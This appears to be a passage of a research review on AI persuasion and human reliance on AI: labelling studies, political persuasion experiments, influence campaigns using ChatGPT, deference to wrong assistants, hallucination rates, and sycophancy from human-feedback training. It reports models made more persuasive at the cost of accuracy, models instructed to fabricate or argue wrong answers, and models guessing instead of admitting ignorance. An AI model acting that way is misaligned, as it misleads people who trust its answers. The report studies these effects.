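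The design may have favoured the AI label. The study described the model as an expert, and the messages relied on facts and logical argument, which people may accept from any source. Few participants probably held strong views on these policies, so the results might not apply to more familiar disputes.

In two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, participants rated headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated (Altay and Gilardi, 2024, *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*). This happened whether the headlines were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants distrusted the labelled headlines because they assumed an AI had written them entirely, without human supervision.

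The results may differ because a headline gives readers little besides the label to judge, whereas a policy message contains arguments. Consistent with this, *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) found that labeling AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another. A photograph is evidence largely because a camera was there, so learning that software made the image removes most of the reason to believe it. Learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't change how good the argument is.

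*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, describes research by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset the loss. The news site The Debrief reports a finding that disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible.

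A label that lowers trust is useful only if it mainly lowers trust in false texts. Suppose a reader rates a true headline 6 out of 10 for accuracy and a false one 5, and a label lowers both ratings by a point. The reader is now more sceptical but no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Accurate labels can also mislead. Nahar and colleagues, whose participants judged fallacies credited to a human more leniently, also tested labels for mixed authorship. Fallacious comments labelled "human with AI assistance" scored 3.37 out of 5 for logic, about the same as those with the human label. Those labelled "AI with human assistance" scored 2.59. Participants took the first label to mean that a person had the ideas and an AI polished them, and the second to mean the reverse.

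People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so only one label was correct, and it made readers nearly a full point more lenient towards fallacies than no label did. A writer who had only lightly edited an AI's text could use the same label, and readers would have little way to check it.

### Displaying the evidence behind a text

Showing readers the evidence for a text's claims comes closer to telling them what they need to know. *Beyond "Made with AI"* tests a panel beside the text that lists sources and shows how many of the text's claims have been verified, for example "5/5". The researchers wrote short academic summaries about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, some accurate and others containing fluent inventions such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China. Each of the 81 participants read three summaries, one with no signal, one with a "Made with AI" banner and one with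 the evidence panel. They rated each summary from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual).

| What readers saw | False text | True text | Difference | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 | −0.21 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Evidence panel | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 | 1.82 |

Without a signal, the small difference between participants' ratings of the true and false texts was not statistically significant, but with the panel, they rated the true texts far higher.

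The panel was always right because the experimenters had set it to give every true text a high score and every false text zero. The experiment therefore shows that people will use a correct signal when someone gives them one, which is helpful to know but not very surprising.

The topics also differed between conditions. With no signal, the true text was always about quantum computing and the false texts were about silk or matcha. With the panel, the false text was always about matcha. Some of the differences in the table may come from the topics. A test that showed every topic in true and false versions under each condition would avoid this problem.

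The researchers separately built an automatic version of the score. Their software splits an answer into factual claims and searches the web for each one. It gives more weight to reputable sources and to pages that closely match the claim. It also generates five answers to the same question and lowers the score if they contradict one another. The researchers tested it on 200 answers from a small OpenAI model, 41 of which a larger model had judged false.

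They measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accurate answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The automatic score reached 0.535 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.64), so it may be no better than guessing. The web evidence alone scored 0.47, partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. Checking whether the five answers agreed did somewhat better, at 0.60, but a model that repeats the same mistake every time will pass that check.

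Another weakness is that the formula, despite the name "Provenance Density", adds up the evidence for the claims without dividing by the number of claims, so an unsupported claim doesn't change the total. If the five answers agreed equally well, a text with five well-supported claims would keep its score after someone added five invented ones.

Computing the score also took an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, too slow for ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Faster software could fix that, but accuracy matters more because participants relied heavily on the panel. The experiment never paired a false text with a panel that marked it as verified, so it didn't measure how much a wrong panel would mislead people.

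## Persuasion by large numbers of factual claims

Readers seldom have a reliable way to tell which claims in a text are true, and a chatbot can add claims as easily as it adds polish. In the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion, the number of checkable factual claims a chatbot made in a conversation, called its information density, best predicted how far it shifted people's political opinions.

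### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, report three experiments in the United Kingdom. 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brings the participant total to 76,977. The experiments used 19 language models, from very small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, to argue for positions from a politically balanced list of 707.

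Participants first rated their agreement with three statements about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then had a conversation of two to ten turns with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the same statements again. The researchers measured the effect of a conversation as the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. Comparing the groups helped them separate persuasion from changes in ratings that would have happened anyway.

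The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved them by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o moved them by almost 3 points more. A smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a single generic one. A month after talking with GPT-4o, the participants who answered a follow-up survey still showed 36% to 42% of the original shift.

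### What made some models more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of extra training. The first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no significant difference to how persuasive the models were. The second used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. Training on human feedback often uses a similar model that predicts ratings instead of changes of opinion.

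The reward model raised the persuasiveness of open models by 2.32 points from 7.3, or about a third. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. With the reward model, a small Llama model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign would not need a leading company's best model. Commercial models gained much less (0.63 points on average), perhaps because their candidate replies differed too little for choosing among them to help much.

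Larger models were also more persuasive, by an estimated 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.50 points, apparently because OpenAI changed the post-training.

The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. In the basic one, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they suggested telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or drawing out their views before arguing. The most effective prompt was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. The prompts to make moral appeals or draw people out did worse than the basic one, though people might respond better to these methods when another person uses them.

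Personalisation had a surprisingly small effect on persuasion. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in the later experiments also their age, education, party and other details. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising increased it by more than 1 point.

When prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between experimental conditions, and 75% among commercial models. These percentages describe differences between the average effects of various models and prompts, not differences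 in how much individual people changed their minds.

The extra claims may not explain all of the increase in persuasion. A prompt that asks for facts can also change a model's tone or the length of its replies. With the reward model, open models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. If that rough calculation is right, most of the gain came from something else, such as better-chosen claims or a more agreeable manner.

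### The loss of accuracy

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its scores agreed closely with two professional fact-checkers' scores (r = 0.84). The average score was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share of accurate claims fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The table shows how other changes affected persuasiveness and accuracy.

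| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling a large Llama model to fabricate information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

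Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used machine learning to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which nearly seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate, in the average conversation.

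Among open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy mainly when researchers or developers tried to make a given model more persuasive. A model that has to find 25 claims for one side of an argument may run out of sound ones. David Rand, who worked on the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth.

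### Voters in the United States, Canada and Poland

Rand also worked on a companion study in *Nature*, which tested chatbots on voters before real elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Support for its candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and about a third of that rise remained a month later. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of the vote, though the two measures are not quite the same. Conversations about policy changed more minds than conversations about personality. Chatbots were also better at winning over opponents than at strengthening existing support.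 They moved Trump supporters almost four points towards Harris, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025), a news agency report.

The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, at about 10 points in each country, according to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a summary of the study on Fabio Giglietto's website. In Massachusetts, a chatbot arguing for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved the measure's strong opponents by nearly 15 points. Most Americans had heard a great deal about Trump and Harris by late 2024 and far less about the ballot measure, which may explain part of the difference.

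In Canada and Poland, the researchers also stopped the chatbots from using some methods to see which ones mattered. When the chatbots couldn't use facts and evidence, their persuasive effect shrank by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Removing personalisation made no significant difference. These results support the British findings, but a model barred from mentioning facts might also argue worse in other ways.

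The median claim scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy, higher than the average in the British experiments. In all three countries and with all 12 models tested, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

### Later tests with newer models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the facts prompt again with seven models, most of them released in 2025 after the earlier studies. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The researchers measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's position afterwards, so their results are in percentage points, not points on an opinion scale.

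In the first experiment, conversations with chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The chatbots had more time to make their case, since the video lasted no more than a minute and the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words per conversation. Participants typed a median of 68 words.

Chen and colleagues copied the facts prompt exactly from Hackenburg and colleagues, but it did no better overall than a plain instruction to persuade. In the second experiment, GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points with the plain prompt to 11.0 with the facts prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 17.4 to 20.3 and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7. Chen and colleagues conclude that the facts prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT, but the gains are small compared with their margins of error. The evidence that it hurts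 GPT is somewhat stronger, because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the facts prompt in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 points to 12.7.

To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that used sources, evidence and numbers more prominently did not change opinions more. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, were most strongly linked to persuasion. GPT-5 used these calls unusually often with the plain prompt.

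Chen and colleagues warn that these links may not be causal. A chatbot may suggest phoning a politician because the person already seems to agree. The voter study gives another reason for caution. A similar analysis in that study found that explicit calls to vote were among the less persuasive strategies. It also linked personalisation with greater persuasion, but removing personalisation in the experiments made no significant difference.

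The ratings also measured how prominent evidence was, from 1 to 5, rather than the number of claims in a conversation. A chatbot that writes over 600 words about the minimum wage probably makes many claims whatever its prompt, and adding more may not help beyond some point. The new results therefore make it doubtful that asking for facts will make any given model more persuasive, but they do not directly test the effect of information density.

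### Do people weigh the claims or count them?

The link between the number of claims and persuasion could mean that people respond sensibly to evidence. Someone who learns several relevant facts about a policy has reason to reconsider it, and most of the claims in these experiments were accurate. Alternatively, people may take a long list of claims as a sign of expertise without weighing each one.

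Bayes' rule shows when a long list should change someone's mind. Each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a policy is good:

$$\text{final odds} = \text{starting odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \dots \times L_n$$

Each L is how much likelier that piece of evidence would be if the policy were good than if it were bad. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the policy is good and hears ten facts, each with an L of 1.2. Their confidence should rise to about 86% if the facts are a fair sample. But a chatbot told to persuade chooses only facts that help its case. If it could have found ten equally good facts whether the policy was good or bad, the list is not evidence either way, and the listener's confidence should stay at 50%. A list can therefore mislead even if every fact in it is accurate. Rand makes a similar point about omission in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively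 sway voters in either direction* (2026).

Older experiments suggest that people sometimes respond to the number of arguments. In 1984, Petty and Cacioppo had students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for a new compulsory exam. Students who thought the exam would affect them responded mainly to the strength of the arguments. The others agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even when the arguments were weak. In an experiment by Chaiken, by contrast, extra arguments persuaded only participants who expected to discuss the topic.

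One might hope to settle the matter by asking whether false claims persuaded people as well as true ones did. Hackenburg and colleagues modelled the average change of opinion in each condition roughly as follows:

$$\text{change} = a + b\,N + c\,F$$

N is the total number of claims and F is the number of inaccurate ones. An accurate claim adds b points and an inaccurate one adds b + c. If c is zero, false claims work as well as true ones, and if c equals −b, they do not work at all. The researchers found no significantly positive c in any experiment, so there is no sign that false claims worked better than true ones, though this result alone does not rule out that they worked somewhat worse. According to the summary on Giglietto's website, accuracy also did not predict persuasion in the voter study.

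Telling the Llama model to fabricate information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. With so small an increase, the test could hardly have detected even a large difference in persuasiveness between fabricated and true claims.

False claims could persuade people under either explanation. Participants had about nine minutes and knew little about many of the topics beforehand. If they assumed that a chatbot usually gets its facts right, which was mostly true here, they would believe its mistakes along with everything else. That would be a reasonable way to treat a generally reliable source, though forgetting that the source was arguing for one side would be much less reasonable.

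Several other findings are just as ambiguous. The effects were larger on less familiar questions, as they would be if people updated sensibly, since new evidence should matter more to someone who has little. But people who know little are also more likely to rely on cues. Some of the shift remained after a month, which fits slightly better with people having thought about the arguments, because under both models of persuasion, opinions formed through careful thought last longer. Still, more than half of the effect had gone by then, and nobody measured how long a shift based only on the number of claims would have lasted.

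GPT-5's results are harder to explain by the number of facts alone. With the facts prompt, it cited more evidence but persuaded fewer people. Perhaps its facts were less relevant, or the extra material replaced something more effective.

A better experiment would vary the number and strength of the claims separately, as Petty and Cacioppo did. It could also tell some participants that the same chatbot had just written an equally long list for the other side. This should make people who weigh evidence sensibly change their minds less, but it might not affect people who take a long list as a sign that the speaker is right.

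People probably do some of both, but the loss of accuracy is a problem in either case. When the researchers selected replies only for persuasiveness, the replies contained slightly more claims, and a smaller share of those claims were accurate. Rewarding persuasion can therefore favour text that looks well informed over text that is well informed, even if readers are thinking carefully.

### Outside the laboratory

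The experiments measured how much AI persuades people who are paying attention. Participants in the British experiments could leave after two turns and still receive their fixed fee, yet they stayed for seven on average. This suggests that they found the conversations interesting, but they had already agreed to take part in a study. Participants in the voter study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside a study, people can ignore a political chatbot, and rival messages compete for their attention. If only 2% of voters talked to a chatbot and it moved them by 10 points, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.2 points.

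Influence campaigns have to win that attention. In October 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to a Russian and an Iranian campaign (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

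ChatGPT's contribution to this is hard to isolate. The local recruits produced much of the centre's published research. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work. In one report, the operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one such event led a member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, a result that owed more to impersonation than to anything a language model wrote.

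The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under seven false names. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and one outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder a few years ago. Fluent writing seems to have helped mainly by getting the articles past editors, whose outlets had an audience that the fake accounts lacked.

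Fortune reported in August 2026 that posts promoting a fake institute, which OpenAI had traced to Russian-linked ChatGPT users, got few views. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes operations that all used AI-generated content but had very different results. According to Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks*, the accounts' reach and coordination mattered more than AI content alone.

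This evidence has large gaps. OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and skilled operators may be harder to catch or may use open models on their own computers. Views and likes are also weak evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. These political campaigns mainly produced articles, documents and posts, so the evidence doesn't cover the long personal conversations that worked best in the laboratory.

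The February report does describe one operation that relied on conversation. Scammers in Cambodia set up a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia and used both automated chatbots and manual prompting to keep the men talking and defraud them. Men who hope to meet a partner have their own reasons to reply, so the scammers did not have to work as hard as political campaigners do to start a conversation and keep it going.

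## Accepting AI answers without checking them

Participants in the political experiments stated an opinion before a chatbot tried to change it. People who ask a chatbot a question often haven't tried to answer it themselves, so they may read its answer before reasoning about the question, or instead of doing so. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines cognitive surrender as adopting an AI answer with minimal scrutiny. Cognitive offloading is broader and means handing a mental task to a tool, whether or not one checks the result. A diner who uses a calculator to work out a tip is offloading the arithmetic, but paying an $80 tip on a $40 meal because the calculator showed that amount would be closer to surrender.

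### Following an assistant that is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online replication. Participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

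In the first experiment, 121 people took the test alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o as much as they liked. Following hidden instructions, GPT-4o randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong answer to each question, with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the questions, and they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

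People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the assistant got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include questions on which participants never opened the chat. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 out of 100, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Participants who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

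The 79.8% figure probably overstates how often the assistant caused mistakes. The assistant's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone were wrong 54% of the time, presumably often with the same answers. Some of those who followed the assistant would have made the mistake anyway, so the 15-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Shaw and Nave also inferred surrender from people's answers, so someone who thought hard and mistakenly agreed with the assistant would count as having surrendered. Still, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

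### Losing the option of saying "I don't know"

Declining to answer a hard question is sometimes the best response. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer any of them. Online texts seldom mention such details, and the AI model used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

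In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult the model. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The researchers later made the AI's answer appear automatically, much as search engines now show AI summaries, and the share who declined fell from 35% to 1%.

The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the experiments that scored accuracy, when no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. The AI group must have missed some questions they would have got right without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

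Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the tool was too unreliable for sensible delegation to explain this. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to make it fail. Someone whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has some reason to believe it about a uniform, and newer models the researchers tried were often right on five of the six questions. The experiments clearly show the harm of deferring to an assistant that is bad at a task, but they are less convincing as evidence that the participants were being unreasonable.

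### Incentives, time pressure and explanations

Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each correct answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Declining to answer had no effect on their pay, so they could expect to gain from answering only if they were more than 50% sure. In the first experiment with payments, people with AI declined 1% of questions without payments and 2% with them. When the researchers repeated the payment rule before every question, the share declined rose from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people who had the same incentives but no AI.

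Payment made people consult the AI less often and answer more accurately. In the first of these experiments, people with AI got 17% of the questions right when money was at stake, compared with 10% when it was not. But by a rough calculation from the averages, the paid participants with AI lost about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost just over 1 cent. Their average confidence was 73.5, so answering made sense given what they believed, but that confidence was too high.

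Incentives worked better in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, perhaps because they came with feedback. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%), so they had not just become more suspicious of all its answers.

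When the assistant was wrong, incentives and feedback raised accuracy from 30.7% to 45.5%. People with the same incentives and feedback got 64.2% right on a question they answered without the assistant, so a wrong assistant still lowered their accuracy by about 19 points. That comparison is rough because each person answered only one question alone. The effects of the money and the feedback also can't be separated, since everyone received both or neither.

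Time pressure made people less accurate but did not make them consult the assistant more. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% when people answered without the assistant. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the assistant was right and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Even with the time limit, people with a correct assistant did much better than those who worked alone without a limit, although participants chose how much to use the assistant.

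Explanations might help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge 20 cases each, deciding either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

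The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. The increase for mildly persuasive explanations was only marginally significant, and extreme persuasion seems to have put some people off. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve. GPT-4o had written a justification for every prediction, including the wrong ones. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, so feedback does not always teach people when to ignore an AI.

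### Feedback and the calibration of trust

Trust is well calibrated when people rely on an adviser about as much as its accuracy warrants. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people calibrate their trust over several conversations. In four preregistered experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again.

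The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false. The first four conversations gave it a track record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how often participants then switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Feedback after each answer | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Right on two | Right on none |
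|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, conversations | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The 123 participants in Experiment 1 felt so unsure about the last question that the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch answers by chance. Yet 61% followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. These participants had noticed the problem, since they rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser was making mistakes and that someone had told it to argue for wrong answers.

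In Experiment 2, 128 people went through the same procedure without learning whether their answers were right, and the adviser's record made no difference. People had done somewhat better in the early conversations, where they started out confident and resisted false claims more than true ones. But they did not conclude from this that the adviser was unreliable. Perhaps they needed more confidence to blame the adviser than to keep their own answer.

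Experiment 3 made the adviser's task harder by having it argue, on the last question, for the wrong answer to whichever question the participant had most confidently answered correctly. Average confidence in those answers was 95%. The 420 participants were randomly assigned to receive feedback or no feedback. With feedback, 21% of people gave in to an adviser with a bad record, which was not significantly more than chance, but 67% gave in to one with a good record. Feedback had taught them to trust a good adviser, which left them more exposed when it was wrong for the first time. Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of people, not significantly different from the 38% persuaded by one that had always been right.

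Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint with the adviser's answer and no argument. Hints persuaded 17% of people overall, and conversations persuaded 42%. A good record also raised the influence of hints, from 6% to 25% with feedback. This suggests that people had learned to treat the adviser's answer as a useful cue, and that the conversation persuaded them beyond the answer alone.

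Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants recruited online. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them from the start, participants ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. At the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record, the figures were already 83% and 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls when people see mistakes.

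But better arguments may explain part of this gap. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as those of the human advisers, who often knew little about the questions. When defending the correct answer, the advisers said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A participant could reasonably have found that adviser unconvincing, even when the feedback showed the answer was right.

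Jones and colleagues also combined the experiments to see whether true claims were more persuasive than false ones. Among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the language models' true and false claims worked about equally well. Among people who were 90% confident, true claims had an advantage of around 17 percentage points. This advantage is not very reassuring, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. People who enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to resist the adviser, but those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about the subject were not.

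These results probably overstate how often ordinary chatbots mislead people, because real chatbots seldom have instructions to defend a wrong answer and the participants earned nothing for being right. But many real users get even less feedback than the participants did. Someone whose career stalls after taking a chatbot's advice can't easily tell whether the advice or the job market was to blame, whereas a programmer who runs code from a chatbot may see within seconds that it fails.

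### When deferring pays

Accepting an answer without checking it can be perfectly rational, since a person who knows less than the assistant may do worse by overruling it. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational. Their averages can be used for a rough estimate of how accurate an assistant has to be before it is worth having. If it is right with probability p, access to it gains 25 points on the questions it gets right and loses 15 on the rest. It pays on average when:

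$$25p > 15(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{15}{15+25} = 37.5\%$$

The assistant in the experiment was right about half the time, and access to it helped overall. With the two conditions weighted equally, people with access got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people working alone.

The calculation assumes that people would rely equally on a better or worse assistant, which they might not if they knew how accurate it was. It also assumes that they would get about 46% of the questions right alone. Someone who would get 95% right alone has at most 5 points to gain and much more to lose. Finally, it assumes that every question matters equally. If the questions that the assistant gets wrong matter ten times as much as the ones it gets right, the threshold rises to 86%. The estimate leaves out the time that checking takes and any lasting effects on skill.

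Many current assistants probably answer well over 37.5% of everyday questions correctly. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, people who behaved like Shaw and Nave's participants would get about 67% of the questions right, while someone who copied every answer would get 90%. Judged by average accuracy alone, the participants' mistake would be deferring too little.

But users can't tell which answers are wrong, so someone who copies everything also copies the wrong 10%, including answers to some questions they would have got right alone. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together needs that particular answer to be right, however accurate the assistant is on average.

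Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong half the time. Someone who spotted every error, accepting the correct answers and working alone on the rest, would have got about 73% right, not 51%. Participants had some ability to spot errors, but not much. They rejected more wrong answers than correct ones, but in the third experiment, which measured confidence for each question, they were about as confident when the assistant was wrong as when it was right.

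### How often models guess

A model can make this easier by saying when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do so with difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) defines a model's "hallucination rate" as the share of questions it failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to a partial answer or none:

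$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, at 4%. The most accurate model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, about 12% of its answers are wrong, so it guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

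When the firm launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 28%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times that (Artificial Analysis, 2025). These figures are only roughly comparable with later ones, because the firm has since removed questions that had become too easy.

A model's guessing rate can matter a great deal to someone who doesn't check its answers. Out of 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, so around 87% of its full answers would be correct. A model with the same accuracy but a hallucination rate of 4% would be much safer to believe, because it would give only about one wrong answer, and about 99% of its full answers would be correct. Everyday questions are probably easier than the test's, so either model would have fewer occasions to guess.

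None of the experiments on deference used an assistant that often answered "I don't know." Such an assistant might make people more willing to admit when they don't know something, or they might just ask another chatbot.

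## How training on human approval produces convincing and agreeable text

Whether a model outputs "I don't know" when it lacks an answer depends partly on what its developers reward in training. Training on human feedback can lead a model to give wrong answers that sound right and to agree with the user.

### From ratings to a trained model

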